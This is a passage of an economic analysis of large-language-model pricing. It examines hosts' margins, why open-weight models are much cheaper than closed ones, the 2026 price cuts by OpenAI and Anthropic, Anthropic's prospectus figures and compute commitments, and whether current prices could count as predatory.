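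MIRI applied this to the original GPT-4, which sold for $37.50 per million tokens. Rumours about its design suggested that it cost about as much to serve as a conventional model with 950 billion parameters. The cheapest hosts' prices imply that OpenAI charged about 18 times its serving cost, a margin of 94%. Together AI's prices give a ratio of 4.5, and Azure's give 2, a margin of 50%. The estimate therefore depends mostly on which host one treats as typical. All three ratios are probably too high, because MIRI used hosts' prices from around the end of 2024 for a model launched in March 2023, when serving was less efficient.

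The cheapest host's price may also be a poor guide to its costs. The host could be losing money to win customers, serving a degraded version of the model, or making a good profit. Suppose one host can serve a model for $1 and the next most efficient needs $1.50. The first can charge just under $1.50 and keep almost a third of the price without attracting competition. *Learning the Cost of Reliable Inference* (2026) simulated auctions in which the cheapest suitable host won each request and received the second-lowest bid. The winners' margins ranged from 10% to 71%, depending on the task and the quality required. Hosts' prices are therefore only a rough guide to serving cost, and can't show whether a closed developer's margin is, say, 50% or 80%.

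Hosts' low prices are even weaker evidence about whether training is contestable. Hosts can charge so little because developers paid to train the models and then gave them away. If developers stopped publishing their best models, hosting would still be easy to enter, but hosts would have only older models to sell.

### Why open-weight models are so much cheaper

Demirer and colleagues compared the prices of 152 models, adjusting for their scores on a combined index of benchmarks. Open-weight models cost 85% to 91% less than closed ones, depending on what else they adjusted for. In the later version, published in the *Journal of Economic Perspectives* in 2026, Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis still estimate the gap at about 90%.

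Most customers nevertheless chose closed models. Open-weight models handled about 25% of OpenRouter's tokens in January 2025, 45% in August and 25% again in December. Nagle and Yue, using data from the same platform, found an average of 21% between May and September, so the August peak is uncertain. They also estimated that closed models accounted for about 96% of revenue.

Some of the gap would exist even in a perfectly contestable market. In the earlier example, a host would charge the $4 serving cost, while a closed developer would charge $10 to cover training as well. The host's price would be 60% lower even though neither company earned an excess profit. For the gap to reach 90%, training would have to cost nine times as much per token as serving, unless the closed model cost more to serve or its developer earned an excess profit.

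The gap also depends on how many tokens each model needs. *The Reaction of Financial Markets to the Releases of DeepSeek R1* (Taboga, 2026) gives the cost of running one large set of benchmarks on models available in July 2026, when the Chinese company Moonshot AI launched Kimi K3.

| Model | Type | Output price per million tokens | Cost of the whole test |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | Closed | $50.00 | $5,631 |
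| Claude Opus 4.8 | Closed | $25.00 | $3,753 |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | Closed | $30.00 | $3,443 |
| Kimi K3 | Open-weight | $15.00 | $2,437 |
| GLM-5.2 | Open-weight | $4.40 | $712 |
| Grok 4.5 | Closed | $6.00 | $640 |

Kimi K3's output tokens cost half as much as GPT-5.6 Sol's, but running the test on it cost only 29% less because it used so many tokens. Moonshot had not yet published Kimi K3's parameters at launch, so no other host could offer the model for less. The open-weight GLM-5.2 was far cheaper, but so was Grok 4.5, a closed model. The cost gap per task between models near the frontier can therefore be much smaller than 90%, and it doesn't always favour open-weight models.

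Benchmarks also miss qualities that customers pay for, such as reliability, privacy and support. Nagle and Yue matched closed models with open-weight ones that were both cheaper and better on benchmarks. Switching would have cut average prices by about 70%, which they extrapolate to market-wide savings of $24.8 billion in 2025. That figure includes whatever value customers place on the qualities benchmarks miss, as well as the cost of switching, so it measures waste only if price and benchmark scores are all that matter.

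The developer's reputation probably isn't the main explanation. When Demirer and colleagues adjusted for which company made each model, the gap was still 87%. This comparison relies on companies that sell both kinds, and those companies may publish only the models they consider less valuable.

Differences between models seem to matter more. Du's index of market concentration fell from 4,558 to 2,086 over three years, roughly like a market going from two equal firms to five. But on OpenRouter, Demirer and colleagues found values between 3,000 and 5,000 within many uses, including programming and health, and nearly 8,000 for translation. A customer with a particular job may therefore have fewer good alternatives than you would expect from the overall number of developers.

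Differentiation of this kind gives a seller some market power, because it can raise its price without losing all its customers. Closed developers' pricing is consistent with this. In a given week of 2025, sellers changed the prices of 1.8% of closed models and 5.5% of open-weight ones. Weighted by usage, the figures were 0.9% and 10.5%. Closed developers were evidently under less pressure to match each new offer, even as dozens of cheaper suppliers entered.

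The gap is therefore good evidence that customers did not treat closed and open-weight models as the same product in 2025, contrary to the commodity argument. It doesn't show how much of the higher price was profit, because training costs, token use and unmeasured quality all account for some of the difference.

The usage data also cover only a small and unusual part of the market. Nagle and Yue put OpenRouter's share at just under 1%. Activant Capital, an investment firm, puts it at 5% to 10% of the world's tokens, but also cites a claim by the host Fireworks that it handles about nine times as many tokens as OpenRouter. If both figures were right, Fireworks alone would process 45% to 90% of all tokens, so Activant's estimate is probably wrong.

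OpenRouter's customers are disproportionately start-ups and app developers. Its data leave out chatbot subscriptions, large companies' direct contracts and models that firms run on their own computers. Nagle and Yue think the data overstate the use of open-weight models, because people who choose OpenRouter like to try alternatives. But Fireworks says that 95% of its tokens come from models given further training for a particular purpose, which OpenRouter does not host. The true share of open-weight models could be higher or lower than OpenRouter's.

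### Control of chips, cloud and customers

Hosts can enter cheaply because they can rent chips, but a few companies control the supply. The OECD cites estimates that Nvidia had 90% of the market for GPUs in 2023 and that three cloud companies had 74% of the cloud market. Some cloud companies also sell their own models, so hosts may be renting from their competitors. Suppose a cloud company raises a host's costs from $3 to $4 per million tokens while selling its own tokens for $3.50. The host can't survive because matching that price would mean selling at a loss. The OECD warns that contestability can weaken while prices fall, and this is one way it can happen.

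Direct access to customers may also protect a company. When Kimi K3 came out, shares in Zhipu AI and MiniMax, two Chinese developers that depended heavily on their models, fell 35% and 17% over three days. Alibaba and Tencent, which also develop models but have large businesses around them, fell about 1%. Taboga suggests that investors saw the new model as a threat mainly to companies without other products or an established customer base. Other news also moved markets in those three days, including renewed escalation of the war between the United States and Iran, so the comparison is only suggestive.

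Narayanan and Kapur expect OpenAI and Anthropic to build similar protection. An AI product that stores a company's documents, remembers its past work and runs its routine processes is harder to replace than a model that answers single requests. Employees also learn to use one company's tools and may forget how to do the work without them. Some attempts have gone poorly so far, including OpenAI's store for custom chatbots, which failed to create a strong marketplace. Software companies such as Salesforce and SAP also already hold much of the business data that would tie customers to an AI product.

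They also list long contracts and prepaid credits as ways to keep customers from leaving. But long contracts can make a market more contestable, as Baumol and his colleagues argued, if newcomers can compete for them before spending money on entry. At renewal, however, the incumbent has an advantage. If moving years of stored work to another supplier would cost a customer $1 million, a rival has to offer at least $1 million more in savings or better service to win the contract. The incumbent can therefore charge correspondingly more for its product, even if it sells API tokens at close to cost.

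## Who cut prices, when, and at what margin

If a company cuts prices because it fears a newcomer, the cuts should come before the newcomer sells anything, as the airlines' cuts did on routes that Southwest threatened to enter. In the AI price wars, companies have mostly cut prices when a rival was already selling.

The first of these price wars began in China in May 2024, when DeepSeek launched its V2 model far below the going rate. About two weeks later, Reuters reported that Alibaba had cut prices for its Qwen models by up to 97%, and that within hours Baidu had made two of its models free to businesses. Lower serving costs can't explain a price of zero, but both companies also rent out cloud computing, so a free model could pay for itself by bringing in customers for the rest of their business.

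### The cuts of 2026

In June 2026, The News International's *OpenAI may cut prices before Anthropic does, report says* (2026) relayed a *Wall Street Journal* report that OpenAI was considering steep price cuts to regain ground it had lost to Anthropic among business customers, and that it expected Anthropic to cut prices too. Such a cut would have pre-empted an established rival rather than a new entrant. OpenAI made its first large cut seven weeks after the report.

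*OpenAI and Anthropic cut their LLM prices by up to 80%* (Woolf, 2026) gives a timeline of what the two companies did between June and September. The table lists the main moves, along with two from November. Prices are per million tokens of input and output.

| Date | Move | Price | What came before |
|---|---|---|---|
| June 26 | OpenAI launches GPT-5.6 Sol at its predecessor's price | $5 / $30 | Anthropic withdraws its two most advanced models |
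| July 24 | Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5 | $5 / $25 | Meta, SpaceX and Moonshot launch cheap models |
| July 30 | OpenAI cuts the price of GPT-5.6 Luna, a small model, by 80% | $0.20 / $1.20 | DeepSeek has sold V4 Flash since April |
| August 10 | Anthropic makes Claude Sonnet 5's temporary launch price permanent | $2 / $10 | OpenAI's cut to Luna |
| August 21 | OpenAI cuts the price of GPT-5.6 Sol for three months | $4 / $20 | Opus 5 and the Sonnet 5 decision |
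| September 22 | OpenAI launches GPT-6 Sol | $2 / $10 | Anthropic launches Opus 5.5 the same day |
| September 22 | Anthropic launches Claude Opus 5.5 | $4 / $20 | OpenAI launches GPT-6 Sol the same day |
| November 9 | Anthropic launches Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 / $40 | OpenAI has sold GPT-6 Astra at $10 / $50 since September |
| November 17 | OpenAI launches GPT-6.2 Astra | $8 / $40 | Fable 5.2 |

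The July launches looked like the start of a price war at the time. Big Technology's *AI Model Prices Are Falling At The Worst Moment* listed three competitive models launched in eight days: Meta's Muse Spark 1.1, SpaceX's Grok 4.5 and Moonshot's Kimi K3. Grok 4.5 cost less than half as much as Anthropic's Opus 4.8. Moonshot also planned to publish Kimi K3's parameters, so any host with enough chips could become a seller. That is about the closest thing to a threat of entry in the 2026 record, and Anthropic did not lower its list price in response. It priced Opus 5's output at $25, the same as Opus 4.8's, though customers got a better model for the money.

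OpenAI's cut to Luna a few days later is the clearest case of a seller giving up margin. Luna was five weeks old, and OpenAI is unlikely to have made it five times cheaper to serve in that time. Unless OpenAI was selling at a loss after the cut, its margin over serving cost at the old price must have been around 80% or more.

OpenAI probably made the cut because of DeepSeek. V4 Flash cost $0.14 for input and $0.28 for output, and Luna had launched at about seven times that input price and 21 times that output price. OpenAI's announcement of the cut included a chart of model quality against cost per task. Woolf points out that at the old price, Luna would have lost to the larger DeepSeek V4 Pro on that chart. The cut seems to have won business. Sacra's *Anthropic*, a company profile, reports that Luna was the third most-used model on OpenRouter by tokens in the week ending August 18. But DeepSeek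 had been selling V4 Flash for three months by then, so OpenAI was responding to actual competition.

The September 22 price cuts are harder to interpret. GPT-6 Sol cost half as much as the already discounted GPT-5.6 Sol. Franzen (2026), in *OpenAI releases GPT-6 Sol and Luna models*, reported that OpenAI credited its lower prices to better inference (the running of a trained model) and caching. Anthropic also said that Opus 5.5 took less computing to serve than Opus 5 and that its price reflected this. Companies have a reason to prefer this explanation to admitting that rivals forced them to cut prices, but new models often are cheaper to serve, and even a monopolist would pass on part of the saving. Rivalry probably influenced how much of the saving customers got.

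Even so, Opus 5.5 cost twice as much per token as GPT-6 Sol. But customers evidently cared about more than the list price. Woolf thought GPT-6 Sol performed poorly, and OpenAI replaced it a week later with GPT-6.1 Sol, which kept the same input and output prices and halved the price of cached input.

### The top tier

Prices for the most capable models moved much less. In June, Anthropic priced Fable 5 at $10 for input and $50 for output, and it kept those prices for Fable 5.1 on September 1. Two days later, OpenAI launched GPT-6 Astra at the same prices.

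We would expect identical prices from close rivals with similar costs, and Woolf describes the two models as similar in size. We would also expect them from parallel pricing, in which each company follows the other's published price, without any agreement, because both are better off if neither undercuts. We can't tell from the matching prices which of these happened.

The prices also differed for cached input, which cost $0.25 per million tokens on Fable 5.1, down from $1 on Fable 5, and $1 on Astra. This difference matters a great deal for coding agents, which rely heavily on caching. If 97% of an agent's tokens are cached input, 2% are fresh input and 1% are output, a million tokens would cost $0.94 on Fable 5.1 and $1.67 on Astra, or 77% more. Anthropic had therefore made a substantial price cut that didn't appear in its headline prices, and OpenAI did not match it at launch.

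In November, Anthropic lowered the headline prices to $8 for input and $40 for output (Anthropic, *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2*, 2026), 20% below GPT-6 Astra (Forlini, *Anthropic debuts updated Claude Fable and Mythos models*, 2026). Eight days later, OpenAI charged the same prices for GPT-6.2 Astra and cut the price of cached input by 60% to $0.40 (Newsroom America, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol, Claiming Frontier Performance at Lower Cost*, 2026).

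If the two companies had been tacitly keeping prices high, Anthropic broke the arrangement by cutting its price. But OpenAI quickly matched the cut. Quick matching makes price cuts unrewarding and, as Schwartz and Reynolds argued, can keep newcomers out.

Lower costs may also have contributed. Anthropic's new model generates tokens up to 30% faster than the old one. Each chip could be producing more, but a provider can also increase speed by having each chip serve fewer customers at once. OpenAI said that on one test of professional work, GPT-6.2 Astra beat its predecessor at less than a third of the cost. The list price fell by only 20%, so much of that saving must have come from cheaper caching and lower token use.

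### While Anthropic's best models were off sale

On June 12, the US Commerce Department used export controls to force Anthropic to withdraw its two most advanced models, which returned on July 1 (Lawfare, *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System*, October 2026; Gangwar, *Claude Fable 5.2 brings big gains in coding and robotics*, 2026). If competition from Anthropic was holding down OpenAI's prices, the withdrawal should have let them rise.

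OpenAI didn't raise its price during the 19 days when part of Anthropic's lineup was unavailable. Two weeks in, it launched GPT-5.6 Sol at the price of GPT-5.5. But Anthropic was still selling its other models, and OpenAI had little reason to annoy customers with an increase it might have to reverse within weeks. According to Lawfare, OpenAI had also limited the initial release of GPT-5.6 at the government's request, so it couldn't have taken full advantage of the gap.

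The day before the withdrawal, the press reported that OpenAI might cut prices. If OpenAI postponed a cut because its main rival was in trouble, customers paid more than they otherwise would have, but this could not be seen in the list price.

### Anthropic's margins and OpenAI's losses

Price changes alone don't show what the sellers were earning. Anthropic's accounts became public on October 26, 2026, in its *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus for its stock market listing. An amendment a week later added the third quarter. *Anthropic's S-1, by the numbers* (Tully, 2026) reports that the company measures its "compute efficiency" as revenue per dollar of computing. This ratio was 2.08 in the second quarter, and Sacra gives 1.72 for the third. Dividing one by each ratio gives computing as a share of revenue. The first-quarter figures below are the nine-month total minus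 the second and third quarters.

| Quarter of 2026 | Revenue | Computing | Revenue per dollar of computing | Computing as share of revenue |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First | $4.7 billion | $3.4 billion | 1.40 | 72% |
| Second | $11.6 billion | $5.6 billion | 2.08 | 48% |
| Third | $17.0 billion | $9.9 billion | 1.72 | 58% |

Price competition probably didn't cause most of the rise in Anthropic's computing costs from 48% to 58% of revenue during the price war. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, reports that price reductions on new models and contractual discounts lowered revenue by about $600 million between the two quarters. Adding that back to third-quarter revenue lowers the computing share only to 56%, so lower prices account for about two of the ten percentage points.

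In its filing, Anthropic blamed $5.0 billion of computing bought under short-term commitments, which it said cost "significantly more" than capacity under multi-year contracts (Rijo, 2026, *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*). The filing as quoted doesn't give the premium, but about 40% would be enough to explain the other eight points.

The second quarter may also have been unusually good. Analytics Drift reports that SpaceX, which rents computing to Anthropic, charged it a reduced rate in May and June. The full rate is $1.25 billion a month, so the end of the discount may explain part of the rise in the third quarter.

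However, the third quarter covers little of the price war, because it ended eight days after the launch of Opus 5.5 and well before that of Fable 5.2. Fourth-quarter results will give a better idea of what the cuts cost Anthropic.

None of these ratios is a gross margin, which compares revenue with the cost of supplying what was sold. Anthropic's computing bill also covers training and research. If those made up 10% of the third-quarter bill, the margin over serving cost was 48%. If they made up 40%, it was 65%. A large training run could also raise computing's share of revenue without changing the margin on each token. Before the accounts came out, PitchBook (2026) estimated the second-quarter gross margin at about 44%.

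The company as a whole was close to breaking even. It made an operating profit of $974 million in the second quarter and an operating loss of $567 million in the third, after $2.0 billion of charges for matching employees' donations. Excluding those charges and stock-based pay, its operating margin fell from 19% to 15%.

OpenAI's reported results for 2025 are far worse. *Anthropic, Adding It Up*, by Cape Fear Advisors, gives revenue of $13.07 billion, costs of about $34 billion and an operating loss of $20.92 billion, figures that the journalist Ed Zitron obtained and the *Financial Times* verified. The net loss was $60.4 billion, but most of the difference is an accounting charge for the rising value of securities issued to investors. The operating loss includes spending on training and research, so it doesn't show that OpenAI lost money on each token. Revenue fell short of serving costs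 only if serving made up more than 38% of total costs. The figures also predate the 2026 price cuts.

### Paying for chips in advance

Anthropic has committed to spending about $895.4 billion on computing and infrastructure. According to Sacra, about $69.8 billion of this falls due in the year to September 2027 and about $447.5 billion before 2031. Payments after the first year therefore average roughly $116 billion a year until the end of 2030. If computing stays at 58% of revenue, Anthropic will need about $200 billion of revenue a year to support that spending. Its annualized revenue at the end of October was $80 billion.

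Tully examined seven of the contracts, worth $630 billion, and found that Anthropic can't cancel 70% of them by value. These payments are sunk costs, since Anthropic owes them whether or not it uses the capacity. A newcomer that wants to serve customers on the same scale may have to make similar commitments before it has any revenue. It also has to compete with an incumbent that has already paid for its chips and will want to keep using them whatever happens to prices.

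Not all of the money is sunk. *Anthropic更新招股书* (吕, 2026) reports that about $213.8 billion of the total carries termination rights or depends on conditions such as suppliers getting their financing. Either side can end the SpaceX contract on 90 days' notice. Anthropic might also be able to rent out chips it doesn't need, if its contracts allow it. GPU rents were rising in 2026, so it could have recovered much of the cost that way.

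Capacity that a provider has already paid for can also push prices down. Suppose a provider has enough chips to produce 100 billion tokens a day but sells only 60 billion. The other 40 billion would cost almost nothing extra to produce, so selling them at $1 per million would bring in an extra $40,000 a day. The provider won't want to cut the price for existing customers, though, so it looks for ways to discount only the spare capacity. OpenAI's pricing is consistent with this. According to TrustList's *GPT-6.2 Astra*, a product listing, customers get 30% off if they can wait up to two hours for an answer and 40% off if they can wait up to eight.

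Idle capacity doesn't seem to explain Anthropic's price cuts in September. Anthropic was short of computing capacity and rented $5.0 billion of it at a premium. Serving one more customer meant renting more of this expensive capacity, which was a reason to keep prices up. Lower serving costs and pressure from OpenAI are better explanations. Idle capacity could become a stronger motive later, if the contracted data centers open and demand has grown more slowly than Anthropic expected.

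### Are the prices predatory?

Under the *Brooke Group* test, a price is predatory only if it is below cost and the seller is likely to recoup its losses. Anthropic's prices as a whole are probably not below its serving costs. Its third-quarter revenue was 1.72 times its spending on all computing, including training, so it would lose money on the average token only if its other serving costs were very large. Individual models could still be priced below cost. Luna is the obvious candidate at OpenAI, but DeepSeek charges similar prices and hosts sell small open-weight models for even less, so a low price for a small model is weak evidence of a loss.

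Subscriptions are a more plausible case of pricing below cost. Anthropic's Max plans cost $100 or $200 a month, and a heavy user can use tokens that would cost far more through the API. The plan could still cover its costs overall. If serving costs 40% of the API price, a $200 subscription covers usage worth $500 at API prices. A customer who uses $2,000 worth costs $800 to serve, but others use much less than they pay for.

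Subscriptions brought in $6.9 billion in the first nine months of 2026, 21% of Anthropic's revenue, while computing cost $18.8 billion. Subscriptions needed a subsidy to cover their computing costs only if they accounted for more than 37% of that total. That is possible, particularly if many subscribers run coding agents all day, but a court would need computing costs for each product to establish it.

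Startup credits are free tokens, so providers sell below serving cost while the credits last. The credits can still make business sense without harming any rival. Suppose a provider gives five startups $25,000 of credit each, and serving costs 40% of the list price. The credits cost the provider $50,000. If one startup survives and later spends $100,000 at the same list price, the provider earns $60,000 over serving cost and comes out $10,000 ahead, without any competitor having to leave the market or the price having to rise.

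The argument changes if the surviving startup can no longer easily switch suppliers, because its supplier can then charge it more. A seller could recoup its losses, including those on subscriptions, from one customer at a time this way, even with plenty of competitors. This is the strongest argument that today's low prices are an investment in future market power, and a legal test based on whether rivals are driven out fits it poorly.

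So far, large customers seem able to switch suppliers. Sacra says companies often use both OpenAI and Anthropic and shift work between them as new models come out. It also cites a *Forbes* report that Spellbook, which makes contract-review software, moved much of its spending to OpenAI after Anthropic launched a competing legal product. Anthropic's five largest customers bring in about a quarter of its revenue, so it could lose a lot of revenue if it raised their prices and they left.

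Open-weight models make the traditional kind of recoupment even harder. If low prices bankrupted Moonshot, hosts could keep selling Kimi K3, because a developer can't take back parameters it has published. The coding company Cursor has already built one of its models on an earlier version of Kimi. A dominant seller that doubled its prices would lose some customers to open-weight models, even if it had driven their developers out of business.

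But open-weight models limit prices only loosely. In 2025, closed models cost many times more than open-weight models with similar benchmark scores and still kept most of the business. If the developers of open-weight models ran out of money and nobody replaced them, hosts would have only ageing models to sell, and a surviving closed developer could gradually charge more.

Investors may not need prices to rise, however. PitchBook calculated that to justify its May 2026 valuation of $965 billion, Anthropic would need gross margins of 40% to 50% and revenue of $345 billion to $450 billion in 2030. PitchBook estimated that the current margin was already in that range. On those figures, investors were betting that Anthropic would sell far more tokens at roughly the same margin, which is an ordinary reason for a company to lose money while growing. Investors who paid more for the shares later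 in the year need either faster growth or higher margins.
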